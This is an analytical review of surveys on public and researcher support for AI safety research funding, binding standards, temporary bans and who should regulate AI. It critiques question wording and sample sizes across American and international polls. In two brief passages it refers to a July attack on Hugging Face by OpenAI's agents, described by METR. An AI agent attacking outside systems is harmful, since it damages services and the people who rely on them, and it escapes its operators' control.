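A year later, the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) offered a closer comparison. It surveyed 2,830 likely voters, whom the institute's *New Polling* (2026) places in ten battleground House districts. After hearing arguments for and against, 49% favoured authorising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, while 23% opposed it and 28% were unsure. In the same format, 76% favoured a bill requiring safety tests before release and 10% opposed it, so support for testing was still 27 points higher. The difference between the parties on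 the research body had almost disappeared.

By June 2026 the gap was only seven points. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows 64% in favour of authorising CAISI and 71% in favour of mandatory tests. But this poll used a national sample and a reworded CAISI question. The January version described voluntary guidelines, while the June version said that CAISI had agreed with several major companies to test their most advanced models, and that a future administration could abolish it. Support may have risen because people had come to value such testing, or because the new description made CAISI sound more useful and more vulnerable. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of one sample.

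None of these questions stated a budget, and a research body can have legal status but very little money. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, claims that Britain's institute receives 16 times as much funding as Australia's. Someone who supports having "an AI safety institute" could have either level of funding in mind.

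### Taxpayers' money

The best available evidence on public funding concerns AI research in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. While 61.2% supported research involving AI, only 46.5% supported federal funding for it and 52.1% supported industry funding. About 20% opposed the research itself, and 32% opposed federal funding for it.

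The same people answered all three questions on the same seven-point scale, so the 15-point drop is good evidence that some people who favor research don't want the federal government to pay for it. Pollsters who ask only whether there should be "more safety research" will probably overstate support for public spending. But the size of the drop could be quite different for safety research. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might want the federal government to fund safety research but oppose its funding AI research in general, because that would speed up the technology.

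Federal funding had more support among Democrats (54%) than among Republicans (45%) or independents (39%). Support varied much more with confidence in science as an institution, from 32% among people with low confidence to 62% among those with high confidence. Opinions on funding AI research may therefore reflect attitudes to science in general as much as views on AI.

Eom and colleagues also asked respondents to choose five principles for guiding AI research and development, and respondents favored values such as safety, transparency and accountability. Research funders can learn something about priorities from this result, but nothing about how large the budget should be.

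Evidence from outside America is thin, and some of it comes from campaigners. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 Australian adults in January 2026. Only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The minister responsible, Tim Ayres, announced in 2025 that the institute would assess AI systems and publish research. After the pollster described both initiatives, most respondents thought they could be effective.

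This supports the idea that unfamiliarity holds down support for research bodies. But respondents had just read a favourable description written for a campaign, which probably made their judgments more generous. The survey also did not test whether they would give the institute a larger budget, and it is easier to judge that something could work than to agree to pay for it.

### A question with a real budget trade-off

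A better question would include what the money would be for, the amount and who would pay. In an American version, the proposal might be for the federal government to raise taxes to spend $1 billion a year on research into preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI. That is about $8 a year for each of the country's roughly 130 million households. Respondents would then vote for or against the proposal, as in a referendum.

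Asking about only one price would reveal little, so the pollster should randomly assign people to different ones, such as $1 billion, $5 billion (about $38 a household) and $20 billion (about $154). As with the cost of regulation, if support fell steadily as the price rose, that would suggest people were weighing the price, and would show roughly how much spending a majority would accept. The Just Capital results suggest that support might instead stay much the same at every price.

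Such an experiment would not need an unusually large sample. With a simple random sample, a pollster needs about 390 people at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support between two prices. If weighting reduced precision as much as it seems to have in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, the pollster would need about 725 people at each price. Testing three prices would then take about 2,200 respondents, fewer than the institute surveyed in January 2026.

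Governments can also fund safety research by moving money from other programmes, a trade-off that a question about taxes doesn't cover. A pollster could test this by asking people to divide $100 of federal research money between AI safety and other causes such as cancer, clean energy and defence. People tend to spread money across whatever is on the list, though, so safety might get $25 from a list of four causes and $10 from a list of ten. Varying the length of the list would show how much it affected the answers.

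Respondents also need to know how much is already being spent. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers whether society should give safety research more priority than it does today, but most of the public doesn't know how much priority it has now. A pollster could tell half the sample the current federal figure and see whether it changes their answers. Pollsters can't do this for company spending until companies disclose the amounts.

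The question should also separate kinds of research. Pollsters could ask one group about funding research on fraud and misinformation, and another about spending the same amount on research into loss of control.

People answering such a poll wouldn't have to pay, so even a well-designed question would probably overstate how much spending they would accept in a real budget. But they would at least have to consider a price, which none of the surveys so far has required for safety research.

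## Does the public want binding standards, even at a cost?

Pollsters have mentioned drawbacks more often when asking about AI rules than when asking about AI research. Several have asked Americans whether they would still want companies to meet safety standards if AI developed more slowly as a result, or if China gained ground, and most have said yes. How much we can learn from these answers depends on whether respondents saw slower development or Chinese gains as drawbacks, and on what other answers they could choose.

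### Questions that state no cost

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults at its own expense on 18 and 19 June 2026. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) found that 89% supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk".

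All three would be binding, but the questions made them easy to support. Support and opposition on disclosure add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option. Many people chose that option when Verasight offered it elsewhere in the survey. For example, 35% were unsure who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Some of the 89% probably had no firm view on disclosure either. The phrase "found to pose a risk" also implies that the danger is already established, whereas a regulator would often have to decide while experts still disagreed.

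Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, polled 2,000 adults in October 2025. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) shows that 76% thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, 12% disagreed and 12% said they were unsure. In the published results, this question follows one about AI being used for weapons or blackmail, which may have made people more cautious.

Support was lower again in a Reuters poll from August 2025. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety and 61% for economic stability. Support for safety rules therefore ranges from 68% to 89% even when the question states no cost, so a difference of a few points in a poll that does state one may not be due to the cost.

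### Rules on ethical conduct

Nearly all of these questions concern safety. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked more directly about ethical conduct in a survey of 2,509 adults from opt-in panels, conducted between 11 and 26 February 2026. One set of questions covered AI programs that help decide health insurance claims, loan applications and hiring. The stated aims were to make these programs follow regulations, protect people's data and avoid unintended bias.

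The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 78% favoured requiring new AI programs to pass a government-designed test, and 74% favoured letting the government audit those already in use. Support was higher for rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). 86% supported requiring labels on publicly distributed deepfakes, and 82% supported banning political campaigns from using them in advertisements.

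These results fit the University College London team's prediction that rules against present harms would be at least as popular as rules against loss of control. But they don't test it properly, because no pollster here asked the same people about both kinds of rule in the same format. The Maryland questions also mentioned the benefits of testing and auditing but no cost, so they can't show whether people would accept slower loan decisions or more expensive insurance in return for fairer treatment.

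The AI Policy Institute asked respondents about a whistleblower bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks or legal violations. It told them that opponents feared costly legal disputes and leaks of proprietary information, and 69% still supported the bill, with 14% against. The bill bears on ethics as well as safety, because the legal violations would presumably include unlawful discrimination. Most of the other polls that mention a drawback are about "safety", "rules" or "regulation" in general, so they provide little evidence about ethical standards in particular.

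### Slower development as the cost

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults surveyed supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. That is higher than the support Demand Progress found for a similar requirement presented without a downside. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

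A 2025 Gallup survey asked adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% preferred to keep the rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness.

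Gallup's question is better balanced than Quinnipiac's, which presented a single proposal. But it asked about *maintaining* rules, and someone who wants to keep existing rules may not want new ones. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The option also combined safety with data security, so it would also have attracted people who cared only about their personal data.

A bigger difficulty is that many Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Another 14% favoured the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to an Arabic-language account of the poll, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" probably made the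 standards more appealing to the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop.

Support for the standards is therefore most informative among the other 23%, who had not asked for a slowdown, including a few people who gave no answer on pace. Since 86% of the whole sample supported the standards, this group must have contributed at least 9 percentage points of that support, even if everyone who wanted to slow down or stop was in favour. So more than a third of the group was willing to risk a slowdown. The true share could be much higher, and Quinnipiac could calculate it from its data.

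### Losing ground to China

Competition with China is a harder test of support for binding standards, because most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China.

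In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 43% of adults surveyed in late June 2026 considered it extremely or very important for America to be the world leader in AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important.

Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but Swartz reports that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it even on those terms. In a March 2025 poll by the firm, a majority wanted stricter rules even if they might make American companies less competitive globally. Swartz gives no percentages for either question, so his article does not show how large the majorities were.

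*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), published by Fox News in December, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This is weaker evidence of support for binding standards, because a voter could want a careful approach without wanting anyone to enforce it.

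In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute presented the drawbacks as claims made by critics or officials. For example, it told voters that critics thought cybersecurity requirements could burden companies with compliance costs and slow development. The requirements still had 70% support, with 14% against, but voters could dismiss the warning if they didn't believe it. Quinnipiac's "even if" wording comes closer to asking people to accept that the drawback is real. The institute's format mainly tests whether an objection is persuasive, and its January 2025 poll suggested that such objections have a small effect, since adding arguments on both sides lowered support for cybersecurity standards by only four points.

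Persuasive objections may not change people's minds either. In a survey published in August 2025, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). This is evidence against the view that people support regulation only because they haven't heard its drawbacks.

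The China questions warn about losing an American lead in AI that few Americans believe exists. Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were unsure. Some people may have accepted stricter rules because they thought there was little left to lose, but others may have been more anxious to catch up, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

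Many people also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, yet respondents generally wanted to slow development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The United States could do both if China also slowed down, but CBS did not report which goal respondents would give up if China did not.

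The NORC poll of late September offers the best clue, because it asked people to rate several government priorities on the same scale. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The gap of over 30 points suggests that most people would put human control first, though rating two aims separately is easier than choosing between them.

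Most people still support binding standards when asked about the drawbacks that opponents of regulation talk about most, but all of these drawbacks fall on the country or on AI companies. Pollsters have not yet asked about higher prices, taxes or effects on the respondent's own job, where those who stress hidden costs would expect support to fall fastest.

### How support for a ban depends on the alternative

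Respondents also give very different answers about banning more powerful AI depending on what else they can choose. The AI Policy Institute tested this in June by comparing three policies in pairs:

- Under "no regulation", all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on the people who use AI, and developers would face no additional rules.
- Under mandatory standards, developers would have to build safeguards against extreme risks into their most advanced models.
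- Under the ban, building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal for the time being, until further research proved that they would be safe.

Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When standards were not an option, they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ban was worded almost identically each time, yet its support was 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation. The published results don't list a smaller sample for either question, so the same voters seem to have answered both. If they did, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

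Support for the ban fell in both parties, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. A parallel set of questions about local data centres produced a smaller drop. The AI Policy Institute reports that 57% preferred banning a data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred the ban when the data centre's AI systems would be subject to safety rules. Those rules came with other benefits, including retraining for workers, so safety may not have been the only attraction.

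People may therefore choose a ban mainly because they reject having no rules. For most, a ban seems to be a second choice after standards. This also helps explain why support for similar policies varies so much between polls. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll rated each policy separately instead of choosing between them. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through online panels between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.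 At least a third of respondents must have supported both, so the results don't show how many would prefer a pause to regulated development.

In the same report, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. This is different from supporting the pause, because someone could hold that view and still be happy for companies to keep improving today's systems.

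Support for standards also depends on the alternative, and the AI Policy Institute found less of it when the alternative was voluntary review. Asked whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government review before release or be free to choose, 65% of voters preferred the requirement and 22% preferred voluntary review. This is closer to the choice the country faced in September 2026, when, according to Claims Journal, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. The 65% is therefore a better guide than the 78% to how many people want binding standards.

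Between 15 and 18 May 2026, a Fox News poll surveyed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. When asked what AI regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026). The sample is one of the better ones, but the question is undemanding, because few people would oppose the public interest and the answer doesn't commit them to any particular rule.

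The table arranges the main results by the cost or alternative in the question.

| Cost or alternative | Survey | Measure or preference | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Verasight, June 2026; 1,690 adults | Disclosure of safety tests | 89% | 11% |
| None | Verasight, same survey | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% | About 20% |
| None | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026; 2,509 adults | Government test covering bias and privacy | 78% | 22% |
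| None | Demand Progress, October 2025; 2,000 adults | Proof of safety before release | 76% | 12% |
| Slower development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026; 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards | 86% | 9% |
| Slower development | Vigers and Lall, for Gallup, 2025; adults | Keeping rules on safety and data security | 80% | 9% |
| Falling behind countries like China | Balara, for Fox News, December 2025; registered voters | A careful approach | About 80% | About 20% |
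| Losing the lead to China | Swartz, for Change Research, April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules | A majority | Not given |
| No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards | 78% | 8% |
| A temporary ban | AI Policy Institute, same survey | Mandatory standards | 66% | 21% |
| Voluntary review | AI Policy Institute, same survey | Required review before release | 65% | 22% |
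| No regulation | AI Policy Institute, same survey | A temporary ban | 63% | 17% |
| None; each policy rated separately | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025; 2,000 adults | A pause until proven safe | Just under two-thirds | Not given |
| Promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public interest | 80% | 19% |

### Party differences and change during 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used a probability-based panel to ask Americans twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share saying "too little" was 65% among the 1,330 people who answered between 17 February and 20 March, and 68% among the 1,320 who answered between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 8% said "too much" each time.

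Chance could explain the increase, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. Most respondents (1,241 people) took part both times, and their average shift was 3.4 points towards "too little", which was also not statistically significant. The Annenberg survey could detect a large change, since it found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. Opinion on regulation looks fairly stable by comparison, at least up to mid-July. The second round ended weeks before METR described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

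In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". That 22-point gap is far wider than the 5-point gap between the parties when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. This is probably because Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record under a Republican president, and Republicans who want safety standards may still think his administration has done enough.

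The NORC poll in September showed a similar pattern. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but that similar shares of each party gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. The parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

It is less clear whether the parties are moving apart. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a 5-point gap, compared with 22 points in the NORC poll. Overall concern was almost the same in both polls, at 65% and 64%. Republicans may have become more comfortable with the pace as Trump argued against slowing down, but the two organisations used different panels and wording, so the change may not be real.

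Annenberg's 68% is also uncertain as a national figure, because another poll found less support for more regulation. In early June, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 registered voters much the same question for the news service The Center Square. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reports that 45% said "too little", 13% "too much" and 23% "about the right amount". The remaining 19% presumably had no opinion, compared with about 1% in Annenberg's survey. Excluding them would raise the lower figure to 56% and Annenberg's to 69%, so undecided respondents account for less than half of the gap. The polls also surveyed different populations, and only Annenberg's found a clear majority of all respondents in favor of more regulation.

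The agreement between the parties on standards may not last if one of them makes AI rules its own cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans in its first survey said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest on any of the eight issues tested, but it is several times wider than the gaps on AI measures themselves. For now, neither party has a clear advantage. In the NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

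## Who should set the standards, and do other countries agree?

Most registered voters in the Fox News poll of December 2025 wanted a careful approach to AI, but they disagreed about who should oversee it. Balara reports that 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate AI. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so the top three options were practically tied.

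The three government options add up to 61%, so most voters wanted some part of government in charge but disagreed about which part. The roughly 38% who chose the industry or no regulation are harder to count as supporters of binding standards. Only 20% of voters preferred rapid progress to caution, so at least 18% must have wanted a careful approach without a government regulator. Women and voters under 30 were more inclined to caution than men and older voters, but they also leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself.

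In October 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, offered different options and asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% picked independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry. A third picked a new federal agency similar to the FDA, 21% picked AI companies and 21% picked an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

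Fox didn't offer independent experts as an option, so some voters who chose the industry may have done so more for its technical knowledge than out of trust in companies. Navigator let people pick both independent experts and a federal agency. The experts could write the standards and test models against them, and the agency could enforce them. Pollsters would get clearer answers by asking separately who should write the rules, who should check compliance and who should punish violations.

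The same Navigator poll found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. The share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of that rise came after the July attack on Hugging Face, but it also coincided with the midterm campaign. The cost of living still ranked far higher, at 61%.

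### An American survey on international oversight

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) examines whom Americans would trust with the most capable AI systems. The three researchers, from the policy research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel in March and April 2025.

Respondents first rated how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% gave the maximum. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples, so someone who wanted only voluntary monitoring could also have answered 10.

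The researchers then drew a list of institutions from proposals in the policy literature. The proposals include an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would register approved operators and inspect the sites where they train models, and a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that several governments would fund together. Respondents chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems from seven options: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above. They didn't see any details of the proposals.

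The most common answer was "none of the above," but more than half of the people who named a type of institution chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues concluded that Americans are open to international governance even though they see AI as a contest between countries. In the same survey, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher.

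That conclusion goes too far, because someone could want a multinational partnership to run advanced AI and the US government to regulate it. The question also didn't specify which countries would belong to the partnership. A respondent worried about China might have imagined a group of American allies, which would help explain why so few of Navigator's respondents picked an international organisation when the example was one run by the United Nations.

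The meaning of "none of the above" is also uncertain. The researchers treated it as having no opinion, but people who chose it could equally have distrusted every institution listed or believed that nobody should operate such systems. The researchers' statistical model gives some indication by estimating how the odds of choosing each institution over "none of the above" vary with a person's other answers, age, sex and income. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring went with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership (e^0.208 ≈ 1.23), 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose each alternative over "none of the above".

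Respondents who chose "none of the above" tended to care less about who leads in AI. This is consistent with the researchers' interpretation, but it would also be consistent with respondents not wanting anyone to build such systems. Asking them why they rejected the listed options would have shown which explanation was right.

Many Americans were also undecided about federal AI regulation in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a survey covering all 50 states. More than a third of respondents were unsure, while 41% expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far.

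### Why distrust of the overseer is a problem

A legislature that writes a binding standard must decide who will apply it, and any choice may lose some people who supported the idea. In the Fox poll, no overseer was the first choice of more than 28% of respondents. But respondents could pick only one, and a voter who preferred Congress might also have accepted a state regulator, so the poll may overstate the disagreement. Even so, an opponent could defeat a popular safety bill by attacking the proposed agency, without arguing against safety.

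Distrust would also cause trouble after a law passed. Regulators have to judge, for example, how well a developer's safeguards must work before it can release a model with dangerous abilities. People who distrust the regulator might see an approval as a favour to the industry and a refusal as political interference. Sargent and colleagues argue that even technically sound governance schemes may meet resistance if the public distrusts the institutions in charge.

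Party loyalty complicates the question of who should set the standards. In Pew surveys from spring 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to the technology news site IT-Online. Democrats were keener on federal rules but had less confidence in the government that would apply them. The positions could well reverse under a Democratic president. A regulator with some independence from the White House might keep the confidence of both parties for longer, but voters would find it harder to hold to account.

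Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 points, and that the federal government did even worse. That question was about using AI, not regulating it, and people might still prefer a regulator they distrust to companies that answer to nobody. Lawmakers can also choose measures that depend less on one agency's judgment, such as published test results and audits by several outside bodies, though somebody would still have to punish companies that falsified their results.

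### What surveys outside America asked

International surveys have asked people whether they want binding rules, whether they trust the regulators, and whether they worry about AI. News reports often treat the answers to these different questions as interchangeable.

The broadest evidence on rules comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG that surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) and *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) cover trust, using nationally representative surveys in 25 countries. The AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, covers trust and worry. Stanford HAI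 analysed the 2025 edition, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* compares Britain with the 32-country average in 2026.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | Demand for rules | 70% thought AI regulation was necessary; 43% thought current laws were adequate |
| Gillespie and colleagues, same survey | Who should regulate | 76% backed international law, 71% co-regulation by government and industry, 69% national regulation |
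| Ipsos, 2026, 32 countries | Demand for one rule, on disclosing the use of AI | 80% on average; 85% in Britain |
| Poushter and colleagues, 25 countries | Trust in own country to regulate | Median of 55% |
| Pew Research Center, same surveys | Trust in others to regulate | Medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China |
| Ipsos, 2025, 30 countries | Trust in own government to regulate | 54% on average; 31% in the United States, 81% in Singapore |
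| Ipsos, 2026, 32 countries | Worry | AI products made 50% nervous on average; 62% in Britain |

The table shows that people outside the United States also want rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that a clear majority in every country surveyed supported international law and regulation. Respondents could support several kinds of regulation, and most did, which suggests that many people would accept more than one overseer. A single-choice question like Fox's can't show this.

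Support for international law was six points higher than the share who thought regulation was necessary, so some people probably agreed with whichever statement they saw. The study also asked people to think about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring or AI in general, so it shows that people want rules for AI they might encounter at a hospital or a job interview, but not whether they want governments to license the most powerful models.

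The 47-country survey's breakdown by group is also evidence against the advocates' prediction that people who know more about AI will support rules at least as strongly as others. People with AI training, younger people and high earners were less likely to think regulation was necessary. Only 54% of high earners thought so, compared with 72% to 75% of people in other income groups. These groups overlap, and Gillespie and colleagues found that people who expected more benefits from AI trusted it more. High earners and trained users expected more benefits, so optimism may explain the difference better than knowledge does.

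A survey question can also mention regulation without measuring support for safety rules. Stanford HAI cites a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% across 21 countries prioritized advancing science and medicine through AI innovation, while 41% preferred to protect affected industries through regulation. Someone who wanted strict safety tests but no protection for affected industries would have chosen innovation.

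### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has a binding AI law, so citizens who say whether they trust it to regulate AI are partly judging a regulator that already exists. Pew Research Center found that a median of 54% across nine member states trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 48% across the non-member countries surveyed. According to Stanford HAI, Germans and Dutch people were among the most trusting, and Greeks and Italians among the least. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU and 44% trusted their own government.

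Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, 48% of people didn't trust the United States to regulate AI and 37% did, so people abroad would probably be suspicious of rules that Washington wrote alone. Even more people, 60%, distrusted China. It would therefore be hard to win public support for an international agreement that relied on each government's word. One with inspections might do better, though Pew didn't ask about either kind.

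In 2026, nervousness about AI products in Britain was 12 points above the 32-country average, but support for compulsory disclosure was only 5 points above it. In the 2025 Monitor, 39% of Britons trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, among the lowest shares in the 30 countries. The disclosure question was about products and services that use AI, so it doesn't show whether Britons want safety testing before release.

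Chinese opinion is relevant to David Sacks's objection that other countries won't follow American rules. China was one of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, so the clear majorities for international law include Chinese respondents. Fear doesn't seem to have driven their support, since Stanford HAI reports that people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half were nervous.

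This is only a partial answer to Sacks, because the Chinese government decides whether to join an agreement, and an online survey can't show how much public opinion would influence that decision. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise official policy, so their views on whether current laws are adequate are harder to interpret than their views on international laws.

### Problems in comparing countries

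Online surveys reach only people who are online, who differ more from the rest of the population in poorer countries. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne study's Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population. In that study, Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, but not on education, and 51% of all respondents had been to university.

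Oversampling high earners probably understates demand for regulation in such countries. Suppose high earners make up half of a country's sample but only a tenth of its adults, and that 54% of them and 73% of everyone else think regulation is necessary, which are roughly the shares in the full study. The survey would then show about 64% support when the true figure was about 71%. It could instead overstate demand in a country where high earners favour regulation more than everyone else does.

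Translation adds another difficulty. The Melbourne team had one translator put each questionnaire into the local language and another translate it back into English. This method catches mistakes of meaning better than differences in connotation. Even an accurate translation of "regulation" might suggest safety inspectors in one country and censorship in another.

Countries also differ in how prone people are to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and in how often people avoid the ends of a scale. These habits could explain part of the 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States on trust in government. Wording matters even within one country. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so "effectively".

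Comparing answers from the same people is safer, because a habit of agreeing should affect each answer similarly. Pew's finding that people tend to trust their own country more than the United States or China is therefore more reliable than any ranking of countries by trust. Pollsters could also compare demand for rules this way, by asking people in each country to choose between mandatory standards, voluntary standards and none.

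## What do AI researchers and other professionals support?

Most AI researchers surveyed since 2022 have wanted society to give safety research more priority, which suggests that public support for early action doesn't come mainly from panic or ignorance. Researchers are far more divided than the American public about slowing AI down, though, and the largest surveys of researchers have included few questions about binding standards.

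### Priority for safety research

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The organisers have repeatedly asked respondents whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Respondents can choose "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" or "much more".

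| Wave | People in the survey | People who answered this question | Wanted "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Up to 1,580 | 72% |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 72% figure comes from a Hungarian press report on those results, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

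In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 34% of researchers said AI safety research should be prioritized "much more" than it was, and 36% said "more". Another 22% were content with the current level, and 8% wanted less.

If each group of respondents had been a random sample, the rise between 2016 and 2022 would be between 10 and 28 points, too large to be due to chance. The increases since then are small enough that chance could explain them. AI Impacts collected the 2022 answers between June and August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so publicity around ChatGPT can't explain why researchers had come to want more safety research by then.

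AI researchers may have changed their minds even earlier. Zhang and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, a strong majority of whom wanted safety research to be a priority. The team wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading conferences in 2019, and about 20% replied. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so some of the change could come from newcomers to the field.

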